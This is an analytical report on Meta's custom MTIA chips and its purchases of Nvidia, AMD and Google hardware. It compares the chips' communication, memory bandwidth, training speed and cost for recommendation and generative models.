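Nvidia's 75% margin means it charges four times what its products cost to make, which leaves plenty of room for discounts. In IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley estimates a 30% margin on Google's TPU systems, which means Google charges only about 1.4 times its cost. But a low margin doesn't make a chip cheap. Nowak's forecast for 2027, $84 billion for 3.2 gigawatts, comes to about $26 billion per gigawatt, which is more than either estimate for AMD's GPUs, though the TPU figure may cover more equipment.

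There is little sign that custom chips have forced Nvidia to lower its prices generally. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0% in each of the first two quarters of its 2027 financial year, up from 72.5% in the second quarter of the previous year. It now expects the margin to fall because of memory costs. The margin is an average over all customers, so Meta could still be getting a discount.

AMD's terms look more like a concession. It offered Meta shares at one cent each, which works like a rebate that grows with Meta's purchases. AMD made this offer while companies were competing for scarce chips, according to Reuters' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026). However, AMD had already made OpenAI a similar offer, so MTIA may not have affected the terms.

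Meta has also begun using Google's TPUs. Two days after the AMD announcement, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that Meta was talking to Google about buying them, and suggested that Meta could get better prices by playing chipmakers off against one another. Google had reason to compete for Meta's business because it hoped to win up to 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. It began delivering TPU systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, and by October Meta was using TPUs in production, Tom's Hardware reported. Using TPUs makes Meta's willingness to leave Nvidia more believable, but it also means Meta would have some leverage without its own chips.

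### Depending on Broadcom instead

One objection to Song's argument is that Meta is replacing its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Broadcom. The Broadcom agreement covers several generations of MTIA, and Broadcom also helps Google design TPUs. If Broadcom ran into trouble or raised its prices, that could affect two of Meta's alternatives to Nvidia at once.

Meta has had this problem before. Ma and colleagues write that Meta put Broadcom switches in its Grand Teton servers partly so it could use network cards from companies other than Nvidia. But its software still needed Nvidia's version of a networking protocol, so changing cards was never realistic. Meta relied on Nvidia's networking equipment as much as before and became more dependent on Broadcom.

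Even so, Broadcom has less leverage over Meta than a GPU seller does. Meta decides what MTIA should do and writes its software, so it could take a later generation to another design partner, though it would have to replace any circuits that belong to Broadcom. Meta can't have another company take over the design of an Nvidia GPU. Liu names MediaTek, Qualcomm and Arm as Meta's partners alongside Broadcom, although Arm's role may concern the processors it designs with Meta rather than MTIA. As in the earlier bargaining example, a rival bid could lower Broadcom's charges even if Meta stayed with Broadcom.

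Meta could also threaten to manage the work itself with the team it acquired from Rivos, but that threat has weakened. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta has laid off about 30% of the Rivos engineers who joined it, and others have left, including co-founder Mark Hayter.

TSMC would be harder to replace than Broadcom. Samsung also makes advanced chips, and The Information reported that Anthropic was discussing a custom AI chip with it. But moving MTIA to Samsung would require a substantial redesign, and the new version would still need HBM.

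### Bargaining while GPUs are scarce

In the bargaining example, Nvidia lowers its price because it would otherwise lose the sale. During a shortage, it can sell the same GPUs to another company at full price, so losing Meta's order would cost it little. In its coverage of the AMD deal, The Information wrote that neither Nvidia nor AMD could supply enough chips for AI. Nvidia's fast growth also gives it little reason to fear losing one order. In November, it forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, 12% more than in the quarter before, according to 박.

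A GPU maker may still care about losing Meta's later orders. Meta expects to buy chips for years, and if a seller charges as much as it can now, Meta may use more of its own chips once supply improves. A GPU maker can also offer benefits other than a lower price, such as earlier delivery or engineering help. Nvidia is helping Meta make Muse more efficient, and AMD has modified a GPU for Meta. Leverage could have helped Meta get both, but a customer of its size might have got them anyway.

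Meta's large GPU agreements limit its leverage further, because it can't credibly threaten to cancel an order it has to pay for. Meta has to pay for only the first gigawatt of its AMD order, although it would give up some AMD shares by not buying the other five. It is unknown how much of its Nvidia order Meta could still cancel.

The custom AMD GPU may also weaken Meta's position with Nvidia. Ma and colleagues report that Meta's recommendation teams chose the smaller design before the company formed TBD Lab, its group for advanced AI models, and that the lab has no interest in the custom chip. They expect TBD Lab to prefer Nvidia's Rubin, although they think the standard MI450 could compete with it. If they are right, the custom chip gives Nvidia little reason to lower its prices for generative AI. Meta would have a more convincing alternative to Nvidia if it took some of the remaining five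 gigawatts as standard MI450s.

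## Which chips train and run the recommendation models

Meta already trains and runs its recommendation models on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips, so recommendation is the work for which it can most credibly take an order away from a GPU seller. Engineers have published measurements for all three, but never in a single comparison.

### Inference on three suppliers' chips

By March 2026 Meta had put hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips into production. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and AMD, reports that Meta has also deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs, mainly for inference. The two counts represent different amounts of computing because Meta needed about three MTIA 200 chips to match one GPU, so 300,000 of them would do the work of roughly 100,000 GPUs. The AMD count may also include GPUs that run generative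 models.

Andromeda, which handles the retrieval stage of Meta's advertising funnel, is the best-documented case of one system running on several suppliers' hardware. Meta (2024) introduced it with neural networks designed for Nvidia's Grace Hopper Superchip, which connects a CPU and a GPU with a fast link. The fast link suits retrieval because the connection to the host processor is often the bottleneck. By early 2026, Andromeda ran on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA hardware, according to The Fifth Person, an investment website.

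The Fifth Person also wrote that Meta had tripled Andromeda's compute efficiency, while Futurum Group's *Meta Q4 FY 2025 Results Underscore AI-Fueled Ads Momentum* lists the tripling among Meta's plans. The gain could come from better software as easily as from different chips, so it doesn't show which supplier's hardware suits Andromeda best.

Meta has not disclosed what share of its recommendation requests each supplier's chips handle. In the closest published figure, Zhang and colleagues report that models compatible with AMD GPUs make up over 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by the resources they use. That figure counts compatible models whether or not Meta runs them on AMD GPUs, and many of them may also be compatible with MTIA.

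MTIA 400 could take over some of the complex ranking models that run on GPUs instead of MTIA 200, since ServeTheHome reports that it has more than 15 times MTIA 200's 16-bit computing speed and five times its SRAM bandwidth. These specifications are weak evidence of how well a real ranking model would run.

### Why communication limits training

During training, the chips have to exchange much more data, because engineers divide the embedding tables among all the chips in a job. The tables can hold over 99% of a model's parameters, Krishnamurthy and Bland write. The dense layers, which turn the looked-up vectors into a prediction, are much smaller. In the simplest arrangement every chip keeps a full copy of them and works on its own batch of examples. One training step then goes as follows:

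1. Each chip works out which table rows its examples need and requests them from the chips that hold them.
2. Every chip sends the requested vectors to every other chip, an exchange called AllToAll.
3. Each chip runs its examples through the dense layers, compares the predictions with what users actually did, and calculates a correction for each parameter.
4. A second AllToAll returns the corrections for the vectors to the chips that hold those rows.
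5. An operation called AllReduce adds up all the chips' corrections to the dense layers and gives every chip the total, so that the copies stay identical.

Some training methods add an AllGather, in which every chip sends its part of a result to all the others. Engineers call these operations collectives because every chip in the group has to take part.

Meta (2026), in a post about its largest advertising model, gives a formula for the time each step takes:

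step time = max over all chips of max(computing time, communication time)

The formula assumes that a chip can compute and communicate at the same time. Even then, each chip is limited by whichever takes longer, and all the others must wait for the slowest chip.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how communication becomes the limit. Suppose a job uses 40 chips, each chip processes 2,000 examples per step, and each example needs 500 vectors of 256 two-byte numbers. Each example then needs 256 kilobytes, so each chip needs about 0.5 gigabytes per step. Nearly all of that data comes from other chips, and the corrections sent back are the same size. If each chip's connections carry 200 GB/s, the two exchanges take about 5 milliseconds.

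Now suppose that training on one example takes 0.3 billion operations and the chip sustains 300 teraflops. Computing takes 2 milliseconds, but the step lasts 5 because communication takes that long. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed would still need 5 milliseconds. Connections four times as fast would cut communication to 1.25 milliseconds and the step to 2.

A further difficulty with GPUs is that their communication software usually runs on the same cores as the model. Transferring data while the model computes, which is meant to save time, therefore slows the computation.

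### How MTIA 300 handles communication

Meta's engineers gave MTIA 300 an unusual balance of resources for this work. The table compares it with the two GPUs that Zhang and colleagues tested. Scale-up bandwidth is per chip in one direction, and the GPU power figures are the limits Meta sets in its data centres.

| | MTIA 300 | AMD MI350X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in BF16 (PFLOPS) | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
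| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 180 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Scale-up bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,000 | 538 | 900 |
| Power (W) | 800 | 1,000 | 750 |

MTIA 300 has about a quarter of the B200's peak arithmetic speed but slightly faster links to neighbouring chips. Relative to arithmetic speed, it has about four times as much of this "scale-up" bandwidth as the B200 and seven times as much as the MI350X.

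MTIA 300 has its network connections inside the chip package, on two chiplets with six 800-gigabit-per-second interfaces each. In a typical GPU server, data bound for another server crosses a general-purpose bus called PCIe to reach a separate network card. MTIA 300's interfaces can together move 1.2 TB/s without using PCIe. Engineers can connect each interface either to chips in the same rack or to the wider network, so Meta can change how many interfaces serve each purpose without changing the chip.

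The chip's 16 message engines run collectives, the operations that exchange and combine data between chips, while its 72 processing elements keep computing the model. Each engine has a small processor core, a unit that sends requests to the right network interface, and a circuit for near-memory reduction, which adds or copies data next to the memory where it is stored.

Meta wrote the Hoot Collective Communications Library (HCCL) for this hardware. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the library carries out a collective operation. The host processor first prepares a complete list of the transfers and additions, including which ones have to wait for others. It copies the list to the accelerator's memory, where a control core assigns parts of it to the message engines. The engines then work through the list without the host.

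In one common version of AllReduce, each chip in a ring receives a block of numbers from one neighbour, adds its own and passes the result to the next. A GPU normally does those additions on its main cores, but MTIA 300 does them in its near-memory circuits, at up to 2.8 TB/s in total. That is more than twice as fast as data can arrive over the network, so the additions don't slow the transfers.

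Meta also made transfers start faster. Normally a chip writes a request to memory and signals the network interface, which then reads the request from memory. MTIA 300's engines write the request straight into the interface, which saves about 800 nanoseconds each time. But the interface has to store the requests in its own limited memory, so each interface can keep fewer connections open. Bland and colleagues write that Meta's workloads stay well below that limit.

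According to Krishnamurthy and Bland, the chip's large memory also helps because it allows bigger batches, so a job needs fewer chips and less communication. They add that each accelerator has its own CPU, which can take over some of the calculations that update the parameters.

### What Meta measured on MTIA 300

Meta reports that large matrix multiplications on MTIA lost less than 0.5% of their speed when collectives ran alongside them, whereas GPUs can lose over 20%. The MTIA result comes from a synthetic benchmark in which Bland and colleagues kept the processing elements of 16 chips busy with multiplications while the message engines ran 100 collectives in a row. They attribute the small loss to the network interfaces using some of the memory bandwidth. The test supports the claim that the two kinds of work hardly interfere, but it doesn't measure how much faster a model trains.

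The 20% figure for GPUs is a loss they "can see", not an average over Meta's models, and software can reduce it. In the post on its advertising model, Meta puts the loss at up to 15%. Some collectives used in training that model occupied about 24 of each GPU's cores. Engineers moved the copying to other hardware on the GPU, which cut AllGather's use to one core and made training about 5% faster. Collectives that have to add numbers are harder to move off the cores, although some Nvidia network switches can do the additions. MTIA 300 therefore still has an advantage over well-tuned GPUs, but a smaller one than the comparison of 0.5% with 20% suggests.

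HCCL reached 940 GB/s within one rack of 16 chips. Bland and colleagues describe an initial set-up with eight interfaces for the rack (800 GB/s) and two for the wider network (200 GB/s), so the test must have used more than the eight rack interfaces. Meta's March specifications list 1 TB/s within the rack, which would require ten interfaces.

Performance across several racks depends on the collective operation. In an AllToAll on 32 chips, half of each chip's data has to leave the rack. That data moves at 200 GB/s, which limits the whole exchange to about 400 GB/s. With 128 chips, seven eighths of the data leaves the rack and the limit falls to about 230 GB/s. AllGather slows down much less because every chip needs the same data, so HCCL can send a piece to another rack once and share it there over the faster links. Bland and colleagues measured 838 GB/s for AllGather on 128 chips. But AllToAll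 accounts for most of the communication time in recommendation models, so the largest jobs gain least from the fast links inside each rack.

Meta also tested a production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters on 40 accelerators, which fill two and a half racks. Its total communication time was 3.9 times shorter than on a GPU cluster that Krishnamurthy and Bland call equivalent, though they don't name the GPU. Bland and colleagues compare MTIA 300's collectives with those of Nvidia's H100 and find that MTIA 300's gains are largest with 16 or more accelerators or with messages over 16 megabytes. The H100 tended to perform better on small messages, but this matters little for Meta's recommendation models, which mostly send medium and large ones.

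If the 40-accelerator test also used H100s, a newer GPU would narrow the gap, because MTIA 300 has 2.2 times the H100's scale-up bandwidth but only 1.1 times the B200's. MTIA 300 would still have a larger scale-up domain, with 16 chips compared with eight GPUs in one of Meta's servers.

Faster communication hasn't made MTIA 300 faster than GPUs overall. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Meta said the chip had reached parity with GPUs at a competitive total cost of ownership, according to ServeTheHome. ServeTheHome also reports a speedup of over 1.8 times in the forward and backward passes, which presumably applies to particular operations.

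MTIA 300 and a GPU could plausibly have the same overall speed even though MTIA 300 communicates 3.9 times as fast, because it does arithmetic much more slowly. Suppose a GPU takes 100 milliseconds per step, 40 of them on communication that it can't overlap with computing. MTIA 300 would need only about 10 milliseconds for that communication. If it took 90 milliseconds to do the computing that takes the GPU 60, both would take about 100 milliseconds per step.

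A "competitive" cost is a modest claim for a chip that Meta designed specifically for this work, and a weaker one than the 44% average saving Meta reported for MTIA 200 on inference. With equal speed and similar cost, MTIA 300 would be worth having mainly as another source of supply, or for the models that require the most communication.

### AMD's MI350X against Nvidia's B200

Meta also trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD MI350X GPUs. Zhang and colleagues compared the MI350X with Nvidia's B200 on ten production models, using the same number of GPUs and the same batch sizes. The last column gives the MI350X's training speed, in examples per second, as a percentage of the B200's.

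| Model | GPUs | Parameters | Longest input sequence | MI350X speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 million | 512 | 82% |
| B | 8 | 100 billion | 256 | 114% |
| C | 64 | 200 billion | 200 | 121% |
| D | 64 | 300 billion | 1,000 | 98% |
| E | 64 | 300 billion | 200 | 94% |
| F | 128 | 3.6 trillion | 1,000 | 92% |
| G | 64 | 30 billion | 200 | 92% |
| H | 64 | 500 billion | 24,600 | 96% |
| I | 80 | 1.9 trillion | 4,096–8,192 | 102% |
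| J | 24 | 20 billion | 700 | 130% |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 101.2%, but the median is 97%, and the MI350X was slower on six of the ten models. It was much faster on models B, C and J, which raises the mean. "Parity" is a fair description of the whole set, though for a single model the choice of GPU can change training speed by a fifth or more in either direction.

Which GPU is faster depends on the operations inside each model, and no simple property of the model predicts it. Models C and E both use 64 GPUs and short input sequences, yet the MI350X was 21% faster on one and 6% slower on the other.

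The B200 is faster at matrix multiplication, which takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X. One reason is that the MI350X lacks hardware support for a number format called TF32 and emulates it with three 16-bit multiplications. This emulation explains most of the MI350X's 18% deficit on model A. The MI350X usually does better on embedding operations and on operations hand-tuned for it. It also did well on small AllToAll exchanges between servers, which helped models C and J.

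Getting these results took a lot of work on AMD's software. That work and changes to the models made training up to 1.5 times as fast as when Meta first moved the models to AMD's GPUs. Some of the paper's authors work for AMD, which has an interest in the outcome. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that Meta had spent at least as much effort optimising for Nvidia. They also checked that models trained on either GPU came out nearly the same, and found that training loss differed by no more than 0.3%.

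### Different power limits

The comparison used Meta's power limits of 1,000 watts for the MI350X and 750 watts for the B200, although B200 servers elsewhere usually allow 1,000 watts per GPU. Meta puts both GPUs in the same air-cooled system, which can't remove as much heat from the B200 because that heat is concentrated in a smaller area. The comparison therefore shows how the two perform in Meta's data centres, and a buyer with better cooling would probably get more speed from the B200.

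The MI350X can also briefly exceed its power limit. Meta's system lets a 1,000-watt GPU average up to 1,360 watts over 50 milliseconds, as long as it returns to its normal limit over a full second. Recommendation training alternates between heavy arithmetic and lighter work such as communication, so the GPU can use extra power for the arithmetic and less afterwards. This made production training 3% to 6% faster.

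The B200 still does more work per watt. If both GPUs drew exactly their limits, the B200's advantage would be about 32%:

(100 ÷ 750) ÷ (101.2 ÷ 1,000) = 1.32

According to Zhang and colleagues, Meta nevertheless bases its purchases on the MI350X's lower TCO, because electricity is a small share of the total. A rough calculation supports this. An extra 250 watts for five years comes to about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost less than $900 at an assumed 8 cents each, not counting cooling. The GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a modest difference in their prices would outweigh that. Zhang and colleagues don't publish the TCO figures, so outsiders can't tell how large AMD's advantage is.

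Meta could still choose the B200 at a site that can't get more electricity. With 10 megawatts for accelerators, it could run about 13,300 B200s or 10,000 MI350Xs, and the B200s would do about 32% more training. Meta would then have to weigh the MI350X's lower price against the B200s' extra training. This is a practical concern because Meta's orders now run to gigawatts.

### What the extra memory is worth

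The MI350X has 288 gigabytes of memory, 1.6 times as much as the B200. The main comparison keeps batch sizes equal, so the MI350X benefits little from the extra memory. When Zhang and colleagues let it use larger batches, its speed relative to the B200 rose from 98% to 102% on model D, from 94% to 110% on model E, and from 92% to 95% on model F. Substituting these three results into the table raises the geometric mean to about 103.5% and puts the MI350X ahead on six models instead of four.

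Larger batches speed up training because the GPU spends less of its time starting operations and more doing arithmetic. On a model that recommends friends, doubling the batch made training 26% faster and quadrupling it made training 46% faster. Increasing the batch to six times its original size added little more, bringing the gain to 51%.

More memory also saves the GPU from repeating work. Training uses each layer's intermediate results twice, first to make the prediction and then to calculate the corrections. When memory is short, software discards some of these results and recalculates them later, a technique called activation checkpointing. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated how this slows training on a small language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The MI350X had enough memory to keep all the results and processed 96.4 examples per second, while the B200 had to recalculate some and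 processed 71.5.

A GPU with spare memory can also hold embedding tables that would otherwise stay in the host's memory, which the GPU reaches over the slow PCIe bus. Better placement of the tables made training over 10% faster for one model that ranks posts in the feed.

Meta can also use the extra memory for a better model. Zhang and colleagues increased the attention layers in a feed model from 8 to 20 and reduced its prediction error by 0.11%. They write that a gain of around 0.1% in a mature model usually takes months of work. The larger model fitted on the same number of MI350Xs, whereas Meta would have needed more B200s.

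These results make Meta's reported choice of a custom AMD GPU with only 144 gigabytes of memory look odd. Meta may want it for inference, which doesn't have to keep intermediate results for a backward pass, as training does.

### GEM, an advertising model on thousands of GPUs

The Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is the foundation model behind advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It has trillions of embedding parameters and billions of others, and Meta trains it on several thousand latest-generation GPUs. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Meta doubled GEM's GPU cluster in the fourth quarter of 2025 and adopted a new architecture for learning from sequences of user behaviour. According to Li, the two changes raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% and conversions on Instagram by more than 1%.

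Meta doesn't name the GPU, but it must be Nvidia's because the servers connect eight of them with NVLink, Nvidia's own link. GEM trains on far more chips than an ordinary recommendation model. Zhang and colleagues report that a quarter of Meta's recommendation training jobs use 8 GPUs or fewer, three quarters use 64 or fewer, and 99% use 128 or fewer.

GEM combines the difficulties of recommendation and language models. It needs an enormous amount of arithmetic, and its inputs vary widely in length, since one user's history may have hundreds of entries and another's tens of thousands. Padding the short histories to a standard length would waste up to half of the computing. Skipping the padding avoids that waste but gives some GPUs more work than others. In each step, the busiest GPU had about 15% more work than the average, and the rest had to wait for it.

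Meta measures the result as model FLOPS utilisation, the share of the GPUs' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic for the model. It splits this into two factors:

overall utilisation = utilisation of one GPU × share kept when thousands work together

Over 12 months, Meta doubled GEM's overall utilisation to between 20% and 25%, while the total computation for training grew fourfold. Engineers wrote new kernels for irregular inputs and used 8-bit arithmetic where predictions stayed accurate enough. They also arranged the work so that the heaviest data transfers stay between GPUs in the same server and only small messages cross the slowest network links.

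Even at 20% to 25% utilisation, a B200 would deliver about 450 to 560 teraflops, if the percentage refers to its peak speed in BF16. MTIA 300 has a peak of only 600 teraflops, so it would have to run at 75% to 94% of that to keep up, which is unrealistic for such an irregular model. GEM also needs thousands of chips, and MTIA 300's links are much slower outside its 16-chip racks.

AMD is a more likely alternative for a model like GEM. Zhang and colleagues tuned one of GEM's main operations on the MI350X until it ran faster than on the B200. They also report results on about 1,000 GPUs for a large advertising foundation model, which they don't identify as GEM.

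### What decides where a model runs

A model's technical needs rule out some chips regardless of cost. For example, MTIA 200 is unsuitable for the most complex ranking models. For training, MTIA 300 best suits models that fit in a few racks and exchange a lot of data relative to the arithmetic they do. A model that does as much arithmetic as GEM needs GPUs, at least until Meta has a faster training chip of its own.

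The choice of chip also depends on whether it is practical to tune each model separately. Months of tuning can be worthwhile for an important model in production, as they were on MTIA 200. In training, however, Meta runs orders of magnitude more trials than it puts into production, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Most of those trials have to run well without special attention. That favours the chip with the most mature software, usually Nvidia's, and helps explain why Meta used AMD GPUs for inference before it used them for large-scale training.

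When several chips can run a model well, Meta chooses between them on price and availability. Such models probably account for a large part of its recommendation training, since the MI350X was within 10% of the B200's speed on six of the ten models. Most jobs are also small enough for Meta to place one at a time, so it can fill a new cluster gradually, whichever supplier's chips the cluster uses.

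Meta plans to extend MTIA to core training, according to Futurum Group. MTIA 400 would be the natural candidate for training recommendation models, because it has a larger scale-up domain than MTIA 300 and a higher peak BF16 speed than a B200. GEM would still be hard to train on it, because Meta divides some of the model's parameters among groups of 128 to 256 GPUs. A group that size would need at least two MTIA 400 racks, and the links between racks are much slower than those within a rack.

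## Which chips train and run the generative models

Meta can use several suppliers' chips for much of its recommendation work, but it relies more on Nvidia for its generative models. Meta trained Muse, its current model family, on Nvidia GPUs, and as of early December 2026 it had not confirmed that any generative product ran on MTIA.

Song told CNBC in March 2026 that MTIA 400, 450 and 500 were for generative inference and that none of them would train giant language models. But the roadmap he co-wrote for Meta that month lists generative training as something MTIA 450 and 500 can do when needed, and Meta expects its latest chips to "lay the groundwork for future GenAI training". Both statements can be true if Meta uses MTIA to train small models or adjust finished ones, and trains its largest models on GPUs.

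On 4 March, a week before the roadmap came out, Li told a conference that Meta planned to develop processors that can train future AI models, Bloomberg reported. She spoke of what Meta expected and was "hopeful" about, so this is a goal for later chips and not a promise about these four.

### How memory bandwidth limits decode

In decode, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory at every step, and each step gives a user one more token. Memory bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling:

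steps per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per step

If a model has 100 gigabytes of parameters and the chip must read all of them at each step, MTIA 400's memory bandwidth of 9.2 TB/s allows at most 92 steps a second. The limit is 184 for MTIA 450 and 276 for MTIA 500.

Serving many users together changes the sum, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With 50 users, 92 steps a second would produce 4,600 tokens. But the chip also has to read some data for each user separately. This is the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens of a conversation so that the chip doesn't have to calculate them again. The formula becomes:

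steps per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (parameters + users × cache per user)

The table is based on an assumed cache of 1 gigabyte per user. At that size, the model and 188 users' caches together fill MTIA 400's 288 gigabytes of memory.

| Users | Data read per step | MTIA 400: steps per second | MTIA 400: total tokens per second | MTIA 500: steps per second | MTIA 500: total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
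| 1 | 101 GB | 91 | 91 | 273 | 273 |
| 50 | 150 GB | 61 | 3,070 | 184 | 9,200 |
| 188 | 288 GB | 32 | 6,010 | 96 | 18,020 |

With 188 users instead of one, MTIA 400 produces 66 times as many tokens in total, though each user receives them at about a third of the speed. At 8 bits per parameter, this model has 100 billion parameters and needs about 200 billion operations per token, so even 6,000 tokens a second would use only a fifth of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. The chip would need more memory to serve more users and more bandwidth to serve these users faster.

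Mixture-of-experts models gain less from serving users together. NVIDIA (2026) describes Muse Spark Open, a coding model whose parameters Meta has published, as having 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion process any one token. Each token passes through 8 of the model's 256 sub-networks, called experts. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up about 408 gigabytes, of which the chips read only 21 gigabytes to process a single user's token. But different users' tokens go to different experts. If 64 users' tokens spread evenly, each step uses about 87% of the experts, and the chips have to read roughly 355 gigabytes, or 5.6 gigabytes per token. This is about a quarter of what they read for a lone user's token. If the model used all its parameters for every token, serving 64 users together would cut the amount read per token 64-fold.

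Spreading such a model over a whole rack helps more, because each of the 72 chips in an MTIA 400 rack would hold less than 6 gigabytes of Muse Spark Open and could read that share in about 0.6 milliseconds. Most of the memory bandwidth would then be free for the users' caches, which can be very large because the model accepts up to a million tokens of context. But the chips would have to pass tokens to one another in every layer that uses experts, so the links inside the rack have to be fast.

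### Why MTIA 200 couldn't run large Llama models

Coburn and colleagues say MTIA 200 is unsuitable for Llama 3 70B and 405B, two of Meta's earlier language models, because it has limited arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth and lacks a fast network between chips.

At 8 bits per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter model fills 405 gigabytes. The 24 MTIA 200 chips in one of Meta's servers have a combined main-memory bandwidth of 4.9 TB/s, less than that of a single Nvidia B200 GPU. Even if Meta split the model perfectly across the server, each step would take 82 milliseconds, while Meta's target for a far smaller model was 60 milliseconds. The chips would also have to combine their results in every layer, and each could send data to the host at no more than 32 GB/s.

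The chip's fast SRAM, which made recommendation models cheap to run, helps little with large language models. The server has about 6 gigabytes of it in total, and decode reads hundreds of gigabytes of parameters before reusing any. Meta needed to change both the memory and the network to serve a large language model, and did so in later chips.

### The case for designing for inference first

Meta argues that GPUs designed for large-scale pre-training are often poor value for inference, so it designed MTIA 450 and 500 for inference first. Any saving matters more as inference grows, and Deloitte expected inference to make up about two thirds of AI computing in 2026, according to Tech Brew's *Meta's chip shot*.

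If the argument is right, an inference-first chip should have less arithmetic speed per byte of bandwidth than a GPU. To test this, the table compares the chips' ratios, using peak speed in the 16-bit BF16 format and Zhang and colleagues' GPU figures.

| | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | BF16 speed (PFLOPS) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 180 | 8 | 2.25 | 281 |
| AMD MI350X | 288 | 8 | 2.3 | 288 |
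| MTIA 400 | 288 | 9.2 | 3 | 326 |
| MTIA 450 | 288 | 18.4 | 3.5 | 190 |

MTIA 450 fits the description, with about a third fewer operations per byte than either GPU. MTIA 400 doesn't fit because it has more operations per byte than the GPUs, so any saving on inference has to come from its price.

The B200 and MI350X are also the wrong GPUs to compare with chips that reach data centres in late 2026 and 2027. In March, Meta wrote that MTIA 450's bandwidth was "much higher than that of existing leading commercial products", which was true of the GPUs in the table. But Nvidia had announced its Rubin GPU in January with 288 gigabytes of memory and about 22 TB/s of bandwidth, and AMD's standard MI450 has 432 gigabytes and 19.6 TB/s. MTIA 400 has less than half the bandwidth of either. MTIA 450 has as much memory as Rubin and 84% of its bandwidth. Only MTIA 500, due at the end of 2027, exceeds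 Rubin's bandwidth, by about 25%.

Rubin's compute specifications support Meta's argument. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 petaflops for 4-bit inference, compared with 21 for MTIA 450, so Rubin has about twice as much arithmetic per byte. A buyer who only wanted decode would be paying for circuits that mostly sat idle. For decode, MTIA 450 would be the better buy if its lifetime cost were less than about 84% of a Rubin GPU's. That seems achievable given Nvidia's profit margins, but Meta hasn't published the price of either chip.

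However, every answer starts with prefill, which depends more on arithmetic speed than decode does. Rubin's faster arithmetic would help with coding agents that read thousands of files, because they do a lot of prefill. Meta can reduce this problem by running prefill on the chips with the fastest arithmetic and decode on those with the most bandwidth. Its MTIA software could allow this because it works with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models that supports running the two phases on different chips.

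GPU sellers can also make chips for inference. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that uses cheaper memory instead of HBM. That December, it licensed technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips keep all their data in SRAM to give individual users very fast answers. 杨 reported that Song does not intend MTIA 450 for this ultra-fast market. MTIA's main rival is therefore still the standard GPU.

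AMD's nearest equivalent is the custom MI450 that Meta's recommendation teams chose. If Ma and colleagues are right that it has half the usual number of HBM stacks, and each stack runs at the usual speed, it will have about 9.8 TB/s of bandwidth, slightly more than MTIA 400, but only half of MTIA 400's memory.

Like Meta, other large buyers are turning to chips dedicated to inference. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* lists Ironwood, which Google introduced in 2025 as its first TPU built for inference, with 192 gigabytes of memory and 7.37 TB/s of memory bandwidth. MTIA 450 has two and a half times that bandwidth but will arrive about two years later. Meta already uses TPUs, so it can buy or rent an inference chip without designing one.

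### What large-scale training demands

Meta trains its largest models at Prometheus, a group of data centres in and around New Albany, Ohio. The post *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs there and a plan for about a million.

During pre-training, the GPUs on a job work in step, so a fault in one server can slow or stop all of them. If a server fails during inference, by contrast, Meta loses the requests on that server and can send new ones elsewhere. Lee and colleagues report an interruption about every 47,000 GPU-hours while Meta was training Muse Wonder, its most capable model. They don't give the size of the job, but the formula shows how quickly scale makes things worse:

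time between interruptions = 47,000 GPU-hours ÷ number of GPUs

A job on 1,000 GPUs would run for almost two days before an interruption, while one on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 28 minutes. After each interruption, the job has to restart from its last saved state and repeat any lost work. Meta measures goodput, which here means the share of computing time that goes into useful progress. Goodput reached more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns by attempting tasks. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the interval between interruptions to over 54,000 GPU-hours.

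Meta also has to keep spare hardware ready. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), citing The Register, reports that more than 11% of the GPUs at Prometheus had failed or were idle spares. At a million GPUs, the same share would be more than 110,000.

Distance also limits how Meta can spread training across sites. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) counts 27 data centres on six campuses at Prometheus, with one campus at least 75 kilometres from the others. A message takes 1 to 10 microseconds within one region of the network but at least 500 microseconds to reach a site 100 kilometres away. According to Kan and colleagues, Meta can therefore keep GPUs synchronised for pre-training within one region, but can spread reinforcement learning much more widely.

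On specifications alone, MTIA could do some of this work. MTIA 400 has a higher peak BF16 speed than a B200, and its 100 GB/s connection to the rest of the data centre is as fast as the one Lee and colleagues describe for each GB200 GPU at Prometheus. But Meta hasn't shown that MTIA can train at this scale. Its published communication tests go up to 128 MTIA 300 chips. The later chips don't improve much for training, because Meta put most of the improvement into decode. MTIA 450 has 17% more BF16 speed than MTIA 400 and draws 17% more power.

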